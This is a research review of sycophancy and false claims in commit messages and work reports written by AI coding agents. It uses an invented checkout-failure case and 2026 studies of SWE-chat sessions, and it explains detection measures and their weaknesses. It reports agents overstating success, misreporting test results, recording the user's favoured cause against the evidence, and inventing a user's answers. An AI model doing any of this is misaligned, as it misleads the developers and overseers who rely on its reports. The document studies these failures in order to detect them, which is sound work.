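# Sycophancy in the records AI coding agents write about their own work

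## What coding agents write down and when a stated reason is sycophantic

An AI coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and uses other tools to carry out a programming task over many steps. Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor are widely used examples. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that such an agent can take a task from a reported issue to a proposed change with little human input. The agent also writes about its work, from a message for each saved change to a closing summary for the user. Later agents and people who did not watch the work rely on these records to learn what happened and why.

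Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to shift its answers toward what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy. Most research on it studies conversations in which a user states an opinion and the model agrees. Sycophancy can also affect the records coding agents write. Users often give an agent a theory of what is wrong, and the agent has to record a cause when it fixes the problem. If it records the user's theory despite evidence for a different cause, the mistake enters the project's permanent history, and someone reading it a year later is unlikely to find out where the mistake came from.

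### The records and their readers

Most software projects keep their code in Git, which stores a project's history as a series of commits. Each commit holds a diff, which shows the exact lines added and removed, and a message in ordinary language. Developers read commit messages when they review a change and again, sometimes years later, when they wonder why a line is there. *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls the messages an "audit trail". About 93% of the experienced developers surveyed for the paper wanted a message to give both the change and the reason for it. Human authors left out one or the other in about 44% of 1,597 messages from five Java projects, and they omitted the reason more often than the description.

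Agents write longer commit messages than people do. Horikawa and colleagues compared the two within the same repositories and found a median of 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. In security-related pull requests, *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found both a rationale and a description in 70.4% of 2,823 commit messages by agents, although the share for OpenAI's Codex was only 31.3%. Readers of agent-written history will therefore see many stated reasons, and they may not know that an agent wrote them, because the signatures that mark agent commits are optional.

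A pull request proposes merging a set of commits into the main code, and a reviewer reads its description before accepting it. Users can steer what goes into the description. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code suggests asking the agent for "more context about the security improvements", which is an ordinary request for emphasis. A changelog lists the changes in each release for people deciding whether to upgrade the software.

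Decision records, often called architecture decision records or ADRs, last longer. Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) described the format as a short text file with the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. The file is meant for future developers, who without the reasons could only accept or change an old decision blindly. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports that in July 2026 several members of a 22-person focus group named writing these files as one of the most common and least controversial uses of AI. They still wanted human judgment behind the rationale. One participant added that the files make up for the agents' lack of memory between sessions.

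The work report is the agent's message telling the user what it did and what resulted. Developers who hand off a task and come back later may read nothing else. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that agents resuming the work in a fresh session also depend on such reports, as do some automated evaluators. Supervisors use them to decide when to step in, according to *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Reports leave out a lot. In that study, a model given only the reports recovered 52.0% of the probed facts about the state of the task, against 92.7% with the full execution context. Leaving out a fact is a different fault from giving a false reason, though a hard version of the example below shows how the two can overlap.

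Agents now read these records as well as write them. Anthropic's *Claude Code*, a guide to the company's agent, reports that many Anthropic engineers use the agent for more than 90% of their work with Git. That work includes writing commit messages and searching the history to answer questions such as "Why was this API designed this way?" If an agent invents a reason in one session, an agent in a later session can therefore take it as fact and build on it.

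### The plan, the log and the record

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) separates three records of a session: the plan the agent announces before or during the work, the log of its tool calls, such as file edits and test runs, and the report it writes at the end. The agent generates the text of the plan and the report, while the software around it saves the log. Agreement between the plan and the report is therefore weak evidence that the report is accurate, since an agent can say it will add a lock, abandon that plan, and still describe a lock in its report.

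Some products make the log easy for reviewers to find. In March 2026, GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced a permanent link from each of the agent's commits to the session that produced it. However, GitHub's session logs include more than the log in the strict sense. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes a page that shows both the tools Copilot used and its "internal reasoning". The model writes that reasoning, so it belongs with the plan and the report. A strict check uses the tool calls and their outputs.

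Even a strict log leaves gaps. Yang and colleagues collected 395 disputed claims from real sessions and had to leave 56 unresolved because the records did not establish the relevant state of the work. A diff provides even less evidence of why a change was made. Tian and colleagues observe that older tools, which generated commit messages from the code change alone, could describe what had changed but not why. A coding agent can also draw on its session log and the user's messages, but problems arise when those two disagree.

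### A checkout failure

Consider an invented case. An online shop's checkout fails now and then. The user is sure that the cause is a race condition, a bug in which two processes touch the same data and the result depends on which gets there first, and asks an agent to fix it. The agent runs 200 test checkouts, and 14 fail. It adds a lock, which forces the processes to take turns, and 15 of 200 fail. It removes the lock and raises a timeout, the time the shop waits for the payment service to reply, from 2 to 10 seconds. Now none of 200 fail. If the true failure rate were still 7%, a clean run of that length would happen about once in two million tries. The agent commits the longer timeout with this message:

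> Fix race condition in checkout

An accurate message could look like this:

> Raise payment timeout from 2 s to 10 s
>
> About 7% of test checkouts failed. With the longer timeout, 0 of 200 runs failed. The original report suspected a race condition, but a lock on the order update made no difference (14 failures in 200 runs without it, 15 with it), so this commit leaves it out.

The short message would satisfy the user, and the shop works either way, but the message could mislead a developer later. Suppose a developer finds the 10-second wait annoying, looks up its history and reads that it fixed a race condition. The developer adds a proper lock, sets the timeout back to 2 seconds, and the failures return. A developer who read the accurate message would have known not to shorten the timeout. The accurate message also records the user's suspicion and labels it as one.

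### Purpose, cause and ground

Researchers were classifying the reasons in commit messages well before agents wrote them. Tian and colleagues found messages that describe a problem, cite a requirement, state an objective or imply the need for a change by describing its benefits. *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel* (2024) distinguishes decisions, rationale and supporting facts. Studying sycophancy requires classifying reasons differently, by who or what can determine whether they are right.

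The requester's purpose is the reason somebody wanted the change, such as "customers are abandoning their orders" or "the auditors asked for it". The user has authority over this purpose, so an agent that writes it down as given is recording a fact about the request. It should not count against the agent that another user would have given a different purpose.

By contrast, a user can be wrong about the technical cause of a problem, such as a race condition, even if they know a great deal about it. The log can contradict the recorded cause, as the 15 failures with the lock in place contradict the short message.

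A record may also give a reason for choosing one solution over another. Suppose a decision record justifies the longer timeout by stating that automatic retries would have charged customers twice. The log might contain a test in which retries charged them once, or no sign that the agent ever looked at retries. The user has authority over only some reasons. If the user simply ordered a longer timeout, the record can honestly give that as the reason, but the user cannot decide how the retry test came out.

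Real messages can name the task and diagnose the fault in the same words. One that Tian and colleagues quote opens with "Fix concurrent problem," which does both, and then describes waiting until a cache has filled. "Fix race condition in checkout" has the same double meaning. An agent's defender could call it the name of the task the user set, but a later reader will take it for a diagnosis.

### The test for a reason shift

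A reason shift occurs when the user's preference changes the agent's stated reason while the work and its evidence stay the same. The test is whether the agent, given the same diff and log, would have recorded a different reason if the user had preferred a different one. In the checkout case, one would replay the end of the session with a user who blames the payment service, or with a user who has no theory, and compare the messages.

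Models do not write the same text every time, so the comparison is between probabilities. Let W be the work together with its log, and let P(r | W, u) be the probability that the record gives reason r when the user favours explanation u. The record shifts toward r if

P(r | W, user favours r) > P(r | W, user favours something else).

A single commit message can never establish this inequality, however wrong the message is.

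*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) gives a related definition for sycophancy in general. It requires that the distribution of a model's answers stay the same when only the user's pressure changes, and that it change when the evidence changes. The second requirement rules out an agent that labels every commit "Fix checkout", which would be unaffected by the user's theories but would never explain its changes. If the log had shown that the lock ended the failures, the commit message should have named the race condition. The paper counts a breach of either requirement as sycophancy, which is broader than a reason shift. It would include an agent that ignored its logs for every user alike, which would report badly even though no preference was influencing it.

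*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: a cue from the user, a response that moves toward the cue, and a resulting loss of what the paper calls epistemic integrity, which covers factual grounding, calibrated uncertainty and appropriate correction. Politeness does not count as sycophancy, and the answer does not have to be false. An agent that writes down whatever cause the user favours can therefore be sycophantic even when that cause happens to be correct.

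The term "sycophancy" is open to dispute here. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object that the word implies an aim to win approval, while the studies they reviewed never measured how people perceive the behaviour. They suggest "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" where perception hasn't been measured. The counterfactual test avoids most of this dispute because it concerns what the record would have contained and can be applied without judging motives.

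### What a reason shift is not

Overclaiming means reporting work as more complete, correct or checked than the log supports. For example, an agent overclaims if it runs 20 test checkouts and reports 200. Almost every user wants to hear that the work succeeded, so an agent can overclaim whichever explanation the user favours. Yang and colleagues also distinguish overclaiming from reason shift, with overstated success in one category and unsupported causal explanations in another. Misreporting in general is well documented, and the same study found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 work reports from real sessions. Reason shift has hardly been tested directly. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) extends sycophancy research to coding agents, but it examines needless code edits and does not cover stated reasons.

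Honest error is often the likeliest explanation for a wrong reason. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) found that only 11.3% of agents' confirmed faulty claims referred to a wrong or nonexistent object. Most named real functions and files but got their behaviour wrong, so the claims looked plausible. In real sessions, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) traces many wrong diagnoses to agents that settled too early on a plausible reading of the project. An agent might misread the checkout log and write "race condition" no matter who the user was. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) rules out ignorance in question-answering tests by counting agreement as sycophantic only where the model demonstrably has the right answer under a neutral prompt. For records, the equivalent evidence is a run in which the user offers no theory and the agent names the timeout.

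The user's theory can also change what the agent investigates. An agent told to look for a race condition may try three kinds of lock and never try changing the timeout. This is harmful, but it falls outside the definition of a reason shift because the work has changed along with the record.

Confabulation is the invention of a plausible reason without access to the real one. A fresh session given only the one-line diff and asked for a commit message might write "Allow for slow payment provider", which sounds right but has no evidence behind it. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for richer commit messages, argues that agents' messages typically summarize the diff and give no context about the decision. Even in the original session, the model may lack access to its real reason. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite research in which models' stated reasoning diverged from the process that produced their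 answers. This problem most affects the stated reason for a choice, because a log can record the tests an agent ran and still contain nothing about why the model picked one option. Confabulation can also combine with reason shift, when the model fills the gap with the user's theory because it is the most readily available explanation.

Sycophancy is hardest to distinguish from legitimate updating. The user may know things the agent does not, and an agent that ignored that knowledge would be worse at its job. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats factual sycophancy as updating toward the user's belief more than is justified by the belief's value as evidence. It warns that reducing sycophancy without deciding how much weight the user's belief deserves makes models less responsive to context in general. *BASIL* (2025) also separates the rational part of a change in belief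 from the rest, using Bayesian probability, the standard theory of how evidence should change a belief.

Invented numbers show what this means for the checkout. Before any tests, let a race condition and a slow payment service be equally likely, and let the user's confidence, which counts for something, raise the odds to 3 to 1 for the race. If there were a race, the failures would have had perhaps a 10% chance of continuing despite the lock; with a slow service they would certainly have continued. The longer timeout would have had perhaps a 10% chance of ending a race and a 90% chance of curing a slow service. Treating the two tests as independent, the odds become

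3 × (0.1 / 1) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 1/30.

The user's opinion raises the probability of the race condition from about 1% to about 3%. Taking that opinion into account was reasonable, but it doesn't come close to justifying the short message.

### Harder versions of the case

If the agent leaves the lock in the code next to the longer timeout, a reviewer who compares the commit message "Fix race condition in checkout" with the diff will find a lock, as the message suggests. The reviewer would need the log to see that the message is misleading.

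Suppose instead that the agent never tried a lock and only lengthened the timeout. A longer wait can hide some races by giving the first process time to finish, so a clean run would fit both theories. Yang and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which an agent blamed one audio component for silent playback. Neither a replacement that built successfully nor a later bypass of the whole processing chain isolated that component as the cause. In the checkout example, "slow payment service" would be as unsupported as "race condition", and an accurate message would report that the failures stopped and leave the cause open. If the agent picked the user's theory, nothing in the log would contradict it, and only comparing what it writes for different users could show that its explanation shifts to match theirs. Too few test runs would also leave the cause open. At a 7% failure rate, 20 runs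 instead of 200 would all pass almost a quarter of the time even if nothing had been fixed.

If the user has evidence, such as having seen two requests overwrite the same order on the live site, which the agent can't access, the tests may have missed a second fault. The record should then mention the race condition and attribute it to the user's observation. The word "race" can also cause confusion, because some people use it for any fault that depends on timing, including a reply that arrives after a 2-second timeout. The user and the agent would understand each other, but the next developer to read the record would look for a lock.

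The user might also dictate the wording, or it might come from a bug tracker ticket titled "Race condition in checkout". A message that cites the ticket by its title records the purpose of the work, and Tian and colleagues count a link to an issue report as giving the reason. The agent can follow the user's instruction and still put the test results in the message body or the work report. If the results appear nowhere, it is hard to tell whether the agent was being obedient or sycophantic.

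Finally, the agent might write "Fix intermittent checkout failures", which is true but leaves the user's theory uncorrected. Li and colleagues count a failure to correct the user as one way of moving toward the user's cue, so this omission can be sycophantic, depending on what the agent writes for other users. An agent that writes the same vague line for everyone is only being terse. But if it names the timeout for a user with no theory and omits it for one who is sure of a race condition, it has left a reason out of the record to suit the user, even though it hasn't added a false one.

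## False claims in work reports from real sessions

Coding agents often give users false accounts of their work, and the best evidence comes from ordinary sessions that developers chose to publish. Three 2026 studies, all drawing on a collection of sessions called SWE-chat, measured how often this happens, with headline figures ranging from 1.8% to 37%. None of them tested whether agents adjust the reasons they give to suit the user's view. The studies did find some wrong reasons, but their methods affected which ones they could find.

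### SWE-chat and its users

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from developers who had installed Entire, an open-source tool that logs what a coding agent does. The logs contain the user's prompts, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their output, and they become public when a developer pushes them to a public repository. The tool also links each session to the resulting commits and marks which lines the agent wrote. A researcher can therefore compare an agent's report with the log.

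The first release, in April 2026, held 5,851 sessions from 205 repositories, according to the *Dataset Card for SWE-chat*. By September the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. Claude Code accounted for 85% of the sessions in April and about 69% in September.

These sessions are not a random sample of programming with AI. The developers adopted a new tool early, agreed to publish their logs and worked in public repositories. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. Some of the worst sessions are probably missing, because the tool commits no log when a user throws away everything the agent produced. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much this could distort their success ratings, which a model judge assigned on a scale from 0 to 100. If users had abandoned 20% of all sessions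 and those sessions scored zero, the average would drop from 73.2 to 58.6.

In 41% of the sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, so the user may have known the work mainly through the agent's account of it. But in the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of turns, while the agent asked a clarifying question in only about 3%. Much of the evidence below depends on the users' objections, because researchers used them to find false claims.

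### How many reports contain a false claim

Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one complete work report from each session that had one. They excluded reports that were out of scope or that they could not classify, which left 435. One author compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool output, and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if it contradicted the evidence or went beyond what the evidence could support. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

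The 37.24% mentioned earlier comes from this sample, in which 162 reports contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

Most individual claims were still accurate. The accuracy figures for FaithDetector, Yang and colleagues' automated checker, imply that about one in five labelled claims (roughly 480 of 2,356) were unfaithful. Each report made nearly six such claims on average, so it had several chances to include an unfaithful one.

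Yang and colleagues present the 37.24% as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for all of SWE-chat. They took one report per session, so a report from a long session was less likely to be selected than the only report from a short one. Some of the 435 reports also contain claims that the annotators could not resolve, and some of those claims may have been false.

### Four kinds of false claim

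To study what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues assembled a separate set of disputed claims. They started with 1,221 cases of inaccurate self-reporting in SWE-chat, labelled for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a study of developers' complaints. They kept the cases in which the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the fault. They also checked each claim against the log, which matters because a sycophantic agent might also give in to a user who was wrong. They were able to classify 339 claims. Some belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

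Overstated success accounts for 69.3% of the false claims. In one session, a user's program was failing because its database tables did not exist. The agent added calls to a routine that should have created them and reported that this "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked again and found that the routine discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. The agent had edited the code but had inferred the result without checking. In other claims in this category, agents announced that a job was complete when a required part was missing, or promised behaviour under conditions that the code did not handle.

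Misreported observations (13.3%) are errors about what the agent did or saw. One agent ran a linter, a program that scans code for mistakes and bad style, and filtered the output to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It told the user "All clean." But the linter can print that line even when it has found problems, and a later check found a formatting error.

Misattributed evidence (8.3%) is real work, or a real result, that the agent credits to the wrong place. One agent repaired a release script, pushed the repair and told the user that it was "already on that PR". The pull request had merged more than an hour before the repair, so the merged code did not contain it.

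### Faulty technical explanations

The remaining category contains 42 claims, 12.4% of the total, and is the closest to the reasons stated in commit messages and decision records. In 25 of these claims, the agent presented a cause as established when its evidence had not singled out that cause. In the other 17, it stated an incorrect rule about how a tool or piece of code behaves.

The case of silent playback described earlier is one of the unsupported causes. An assessment that the agent had delegated suggested that one audio component might not be receiving sound from the others. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that the component "doesn't carry audio data". An agent can evidently give a false reason just by leaving out "might" when it summarizes, without any influence from the user.

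One of the wrong rules concerned a tool called Fractor, which normally prints "Fractor is done!" when it finishes. An agent investigating why the message had not appeared said that Fractor does not print it in dry-run mode, where a tool shows what it would change without changing anything. The user then disproved the rule with output from a dry run that included the message, but the missing message remained unexplained.

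In both cases the explanation seems to have come from the agent, and the Fractor user disputed it. The four categories do not show whether an explanation matched something the user had already suggested. Some of the 42 claims could therefore be sycophantic, but readers cannot identify them from the published results.

The 12.4% probably understates the share of false reporting that consists of faulty explanations. When an agent claims that a feature works, the user can try it and complain if it fails. But when an agent fixes a bug and misstates the cause, the user has no failure to notice. The random sample of 435 reports avoids this problem, but Yang and colleagues do not break down the unfaithful claims in that sample by category.

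### The cost of a challenged claim

Yang and colleagues followed 286 disputed cases from the agent's report to the last exchange about the problem. On average, a case took 4.29 further user turns, about 35 tool calls and 12.71 minutes. Some long cases raise these averages, and the medians are three turns, 19 tool calls and 5.57 minutes. The slowest tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times include only the periods when the agent was responding or running tools, so they leave out the time users spent reading, testing and typing.

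Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of 849 messages from cases where an agent falsely reported its work, compared with 17.90% of 849 messages from other sessions. Excluding the messages that first challenged a claim, the share in the false-report cases was still 30.71%. A model labeled the messages, and the authors reviewed the labels. In many of these cases the software was still broken, which also annoyed the users.

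Sometimes the agent also had to correct a written record. One agent added four to-do files to a project that already had six, and reported that the number had gone from 6 to 14. When the user asked how that could be, the agent recounted, found ten, and corrected the number in the project's status file. The correction then reached the main code through a pull request. If the user had not asked, the wrong number would have stayed in the file, where the next person or agent could have relied on it. The measured effects cover only false claims that somebody noticed, and unnoticed ones may affect people outside the session.

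### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* covers a larger and more varied set of sessions. It combines 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat with 14,789 that developers exported using SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories. Most of the SpecStory sessions took place in code editors such as Cursor, while the SWE-chat sessions ran from the command line.

The researchers counted an episode of "misalignment" only when the developer objected in the conversation. A language model extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, and a second pass removed those that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two annotators examined 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

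Inaccurate self-reporting appears in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes. In one such case, a developer asked the agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was finished and the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

Most errors about technical causes fall into a separate category, misdiagnosis of the project, which covers 11.56% of episodes. One developer pasted build errors that named specific source files. The agent answered that those files did not exist and blamed an outdated configuration at Netlify, the hosting service. The developer ran the build again and got errors from the same files. The agent had contradicted the user's evidence with a wrong diagnosis, which is close to the opposite of sycophancy.

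Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user turn fell while the share that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose. It would be easy to conclude from the rising share that agents were misreporting their work more often. But the share also depends on how common all the other problems are:

self-reporting episodes per turn = share of episodes × all episodes per turn.

Suppose 1,000 user turns once led to 100 episodes, 20 of them about self-reporting, and now lead to 60, 15 of them about self-reporting. The share has risen from 20% to 25%, but users meet the problem a quarter less often. Something similar probably happened in the real data. The fitted trend implies a drop of about 0.12 episodes per turn over the fifteen months, which is large given that the average was 0.132 for sessions in code editors and 0.051 for command-line sessions. The share of self-reporting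 episodes would have had to grow enormously to cancel out that drop.

The mix of tools also changed. Command-line sessions are concentrated in the later months, and self-reporting accounts for 26.66% of their episodes, against 20.36% in code editors. The rise in this share is not statistically significant within either group. Because the study counts complaints, the share would also rise if developers got better at spotting false reports.

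### Transluce's test for overselling

A model judge can look for false claims that nobody complained about. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), from the AI research organisation Transluce, applied such a judge to about 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own programming work. The study calls one form of overclaiming "overselling". An agent oversells when its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is materially better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supports.

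The judge, Claude Opus 5, followed a written procedure. It collected what the agent claimed to have done and checked, including in commit messages and pull request descriptions, and then looked for the evidence behind each claim. A claim counted as overselling if the evidence contradicted it or if the agent presented something as working or verified without having checked it.

To exclude trivial cases, the team counted a claim only if an accurate statement, such as "I did not run the tests", would have been easy to make, and if the claim could mislead a reasonable user about what to do next. A caveat excused the agent only if it named the specific gap. A claim that met these conditions counted even if the agent corrected it later.

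In a borderline case among the team's worked examples, an agent listed a new link in a website's sidebar under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The team counts this as overselling, but not as severe, because the user could check the link at a glance.

To count as severe, overselling had to have serious consequences, such as untested code going live under a false assurance, or be flagrant. Flagrant cases include an agent reporting success after reading a failing test, or inventing a user's answers in a decisions file. The team told the judge not to rate a claim as severe if the agent seemed to believe it and had some real basis for it. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it.

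The judge found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%, or about 86 sessions. In 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work, the same judge found rates of 5.7% and 0.1%. The tasks, the models and the developers' working habits could all have contributed to the difference, so 34.7% is not a reliable estimate for coding agents in general.

The SWE-chat result also depends heavily on one model. Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 78% of the sessions, and overselling appeared in 34.5% of its sessions. The rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was 17.4%, but that is based on only 46 sessions. The Docent team warns against comparing the models because developers used them for different tasks.

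### Why the three figures differ

The studies counted different things, and only one of them required a complaint.

| Study | What it counted | Complaint required? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Work reports with at least one unfaithful claim | No | 37.24% of 435 reports |
| *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* | Misalignment episodes that involved inaccurate self-reporting | Yes | 22.58% of 16,118 episodes |
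| Transluce, all cases | SWE-chat sessions with overselling | No | 34.7% of 4,788 sessions |
| Transluce, severe cases | SWE-chat sessions with severe overselling | No | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions |

The gap between 37.24% and 1.8% exists mostly because the lower figure counts only severe cases. Without the severity requirement, the Transluce figure is 34.7%, and chance alone could explain the remaining difference, since a sample of 435 reports has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. However, the close match is partly a coincidence, because two differences in method partly offset each other. The Transluce judge read everything the agent wrote in a session, which gave it more chances to find a fault than a single report would, but it ignored false statements that did not make the work look better than it was.

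The 22.58% figure is a share of episodes in which a developer had already objected to something, so it isn't directly comparable to a share of reports or sessions. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, which would affect at most 18% of the 20,574 sessions even if each came from a different one.

The 1,221 SWE-chat cases that Yang and colleagues started from would affect at most 21% of the 5,785 sessions, well below the 34.7% in which the Transluce judge found overselling. The comparison is rough, because the two studies defined the problem differently and the extraction for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* favoured precision over completeness. Still, it suggests that users don't comment on a good deal of overselling.

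The studies also share much of their data. All used SWE-chat, and the four categories of false claim are based on cases that the complaint study had already labelled. Their broad agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement across three separate datasets would be.

### False reasons that please the user

A false reason is especially hard to find when it matches what the user already thinks. In the checkout example, the message "Fix race condition in checkout" fits the user's theory and the shop works again, so the user has no reason to complain. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* would miss this case because it only includes cases where the user objected. The set of 339 disputed claims would also miss it, because it requires an objection followed by an admission. An agent that was better at flattering users' theories would therefore look better in both.

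The random sample of work reports does not depend on complaints. If the agent repeated its diagnosis in the closing report, an annotator could see from the log that the lock had made no difference and mark the claim as unfaithful. The Transluce judge also read commit messages, but it might well not have flagged this one, because the longer timeout did stop the failures and the message does not make the work look more complete or better tested than it was.

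Another of the team's worked examples applies the test to an invented reason. An agent restored some lines that an earlier change had removed from a configuration file, ran the tests and reported the results accurately. It also guessed, without evidence, why the lines had been removed. Under the team's instructions, the guess is immaterial because no reasonable user would plan the next step differently because of it. That is fair to the user in the session, who wanted the lines back. But if the guess entered the project's history, a developer considering removing the lines again a year later might rely on it.

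Omissions are harder to detect than false statements. The Docent team found it difficult to catch agents that misled by leaving something out, because the judge had to check the entire session. An agent that wrote "Fix intermittent checkout failures" to avoid contradicting the user would be hard to catch for the same reason.

Even a complete list of false reasons would not show why the agents gave them. If annotators found 100 wrong diagnoses in SWE-chat that matched the user's earlier suggestion, some could be honest errors, and others could come from agents that had investigated only what the user pointed them to. Detecting a reason shift requires comparing what an agent writes for different users, but each session records what an agent wrote for only one.

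## Reports that follow the announced plan and decision files with invented choices

Within a single session, a user can check a work report against the log and against the plan the agent announced before it started. A report that matches the plan is likely to reassure a user who read or approved that plan. An agent that abandons its plan but still writes a report that matches it may be telling the user what they expect to hear. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for this pattern in the 5,851 sessions of the first SWE-chat release and found it, but part of the result comes from how they measured it.

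### How little of the log a report mentions

They first measured omission, the share of logged actions that the report leaves out:

omission = 1 − (actions that at least one claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)

A language model split each report into claims, then fixed rules and a model together matched each claim to at most one action. Across 5,115 sessions, the reports omitted an average of 90.6% of executed actions.

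The 9.4% figure is low mostly because reports are short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a report with four claims can cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or 6.8%. A claim such as "updated all twelve handlers" counts as only one edit.

A second measure has the same weakness. A model read only the report and listed the types of action it implied. The researchers then compared the list with the log using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards both correctness and completeness. The average was 0.202 and the median 0.143. A list of four correct actions scores only 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.127 against a log of 59 actions. The test by Xu and colleagues described earlier, which used questions about the state of the task, is a better guide to how useful reports are.

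Omission was also only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. An unsupported claim is more worrying than an omission. In one session the researchers checked by hand, the agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files, not run them.

### Measuring drift toward the plan

To compare the plan, the log and the report, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced each to a sequence of action types. There are six types, including READ, WRITE and EXECUTE, which covers running commands and tests. They then computed the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two sequences, which is the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a plan P, a log L and a report R, where |P| is the number of steps in the plan, divergence is

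Div = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|.

It is 0 when the log contains every planned step in the planned order, and 1 when it contains none of them. The share of the report that fits inside another sequence X is

C(R, X) = LCS(R, X) / |R|,

and the repair index is

Rep = C(R, P) − C(R, L).

The index is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests (READ, WRITE, EXECUTE). Instead, it reads the file, changes it twice and reads it again (READ, WRITE, WRITE, READ). It reports that it changed the file and ran the tests (WRITE, EXECUTE). The log contains two of the three planned steps in order, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Both reported steps fit the plan (2/2 = 1), but only WRITE fits the log (1/2 = 0.5), so the repair index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

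All three records were available for 2,327 sessions. The repair index had a median of zero and was positive in 38.7% of sessions, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. With a similarity formula that penalizes the log for being long, the index was positive in 73.1% of sessions. The index tended to be higher when agents departed further from their plans, with a Spearman correlation of 0.548 (this measures how consistently two quantities rise together, on a scale from −1 to 1). The median index was negative when agents followed their plans exactly and positive when they departed furthest from them.

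Agents often depart from their plans, and this is often harmless. They dropped an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, and developers were no more likely to revise the code afterwards when the agent had diverged. A departure becomes a concern when the report hides it.

### The built-in part of the correlation

When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order. Any series of steps that the report shares with the plan is therefore also in the log, so C(R, L) is at least C(R, P) and the index cannot be positive. The median for those sessions would have been zero or lower whatever the agents had written.

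A similar limit applies at other levels of divergence. The log is missing Div × |P| of the planned steps, so the report can fit the plan better than the log by at most that many steps:

Rep ≤ Div × |P| / |R|.

In the example above, the limit is 0.33 × 3 / 2 = 0.5, so the index was already at its maximum. The limit rises with divergence, which helps to produce the correlation. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report, the estimated effect of divergence barely changed (from 0.771 to 0.731), but that control can't remove the problem because the limit depends on divergence itself.

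The index can also rise when the report never changes. Suppose an agent always plans READ, WRITE, EXECUTE and ends every session with the same report, WRITE, EXECUTE:

| Log | Divergence | Repair index |
|---|---|---|
| READ, WRITE, EXECUTE | 0 | 0 |
| READ, WRITE, WRITE, READ | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| READ, READ | 0.67 | 1 |

The correlation is perfect. The report is false in the second and third sessions, but the agent is repeating boilerplate and has not adjusted anything to fit the plan.

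Even a truthful report can score above zero. An agent might plan to run the tests and then edit the code, but edit the code first. If it reports "The tests pass after my change to the parser," it mentions the tests before the edit, as the plan did, so the index is 0.5.

Sorting actions into types may also have introduced errors. The researchers classified tool calls by tool and command, but plans and reports by their wording. If "check that it builds" counted as READ in the plan and the report while the build command counted as EXECUTE in the log, divergence and repair would both go up without any misreporting.

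These problems don't explain everything. If agents listed only steps from their logs, in the order they took them, the index would never be positive, so the 38.7% needs some explanation. One could estimate how much of the correlation is built in by pairing each plan and log with a report of the same length from a different session, and recomputing the correlation many times. An agent cannot have fitted its report to a plan from another session, so any correlation that remained would be an artefact of the method. Ideally the swapped report would come from a similar task, because reports on bug fixes tend to look alike. Only the amount by which 0.548 exceeds the correlation for swapped reports would be evidence that agents fit their reports to their own plans.

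### Plans are not preferences

Even a large excess would be weak evidence of sycophancy, because the plan is only a proxy for what the user wants to hear. The agent wrote the plan, and the user may never have read it or may be glad that the agent dropped a bad step. It is also unclear what counts as the plan. In 535 sessions, the agent left both a formal task list and a prose plan, which matched poorly, with an average F1 of 0.275.

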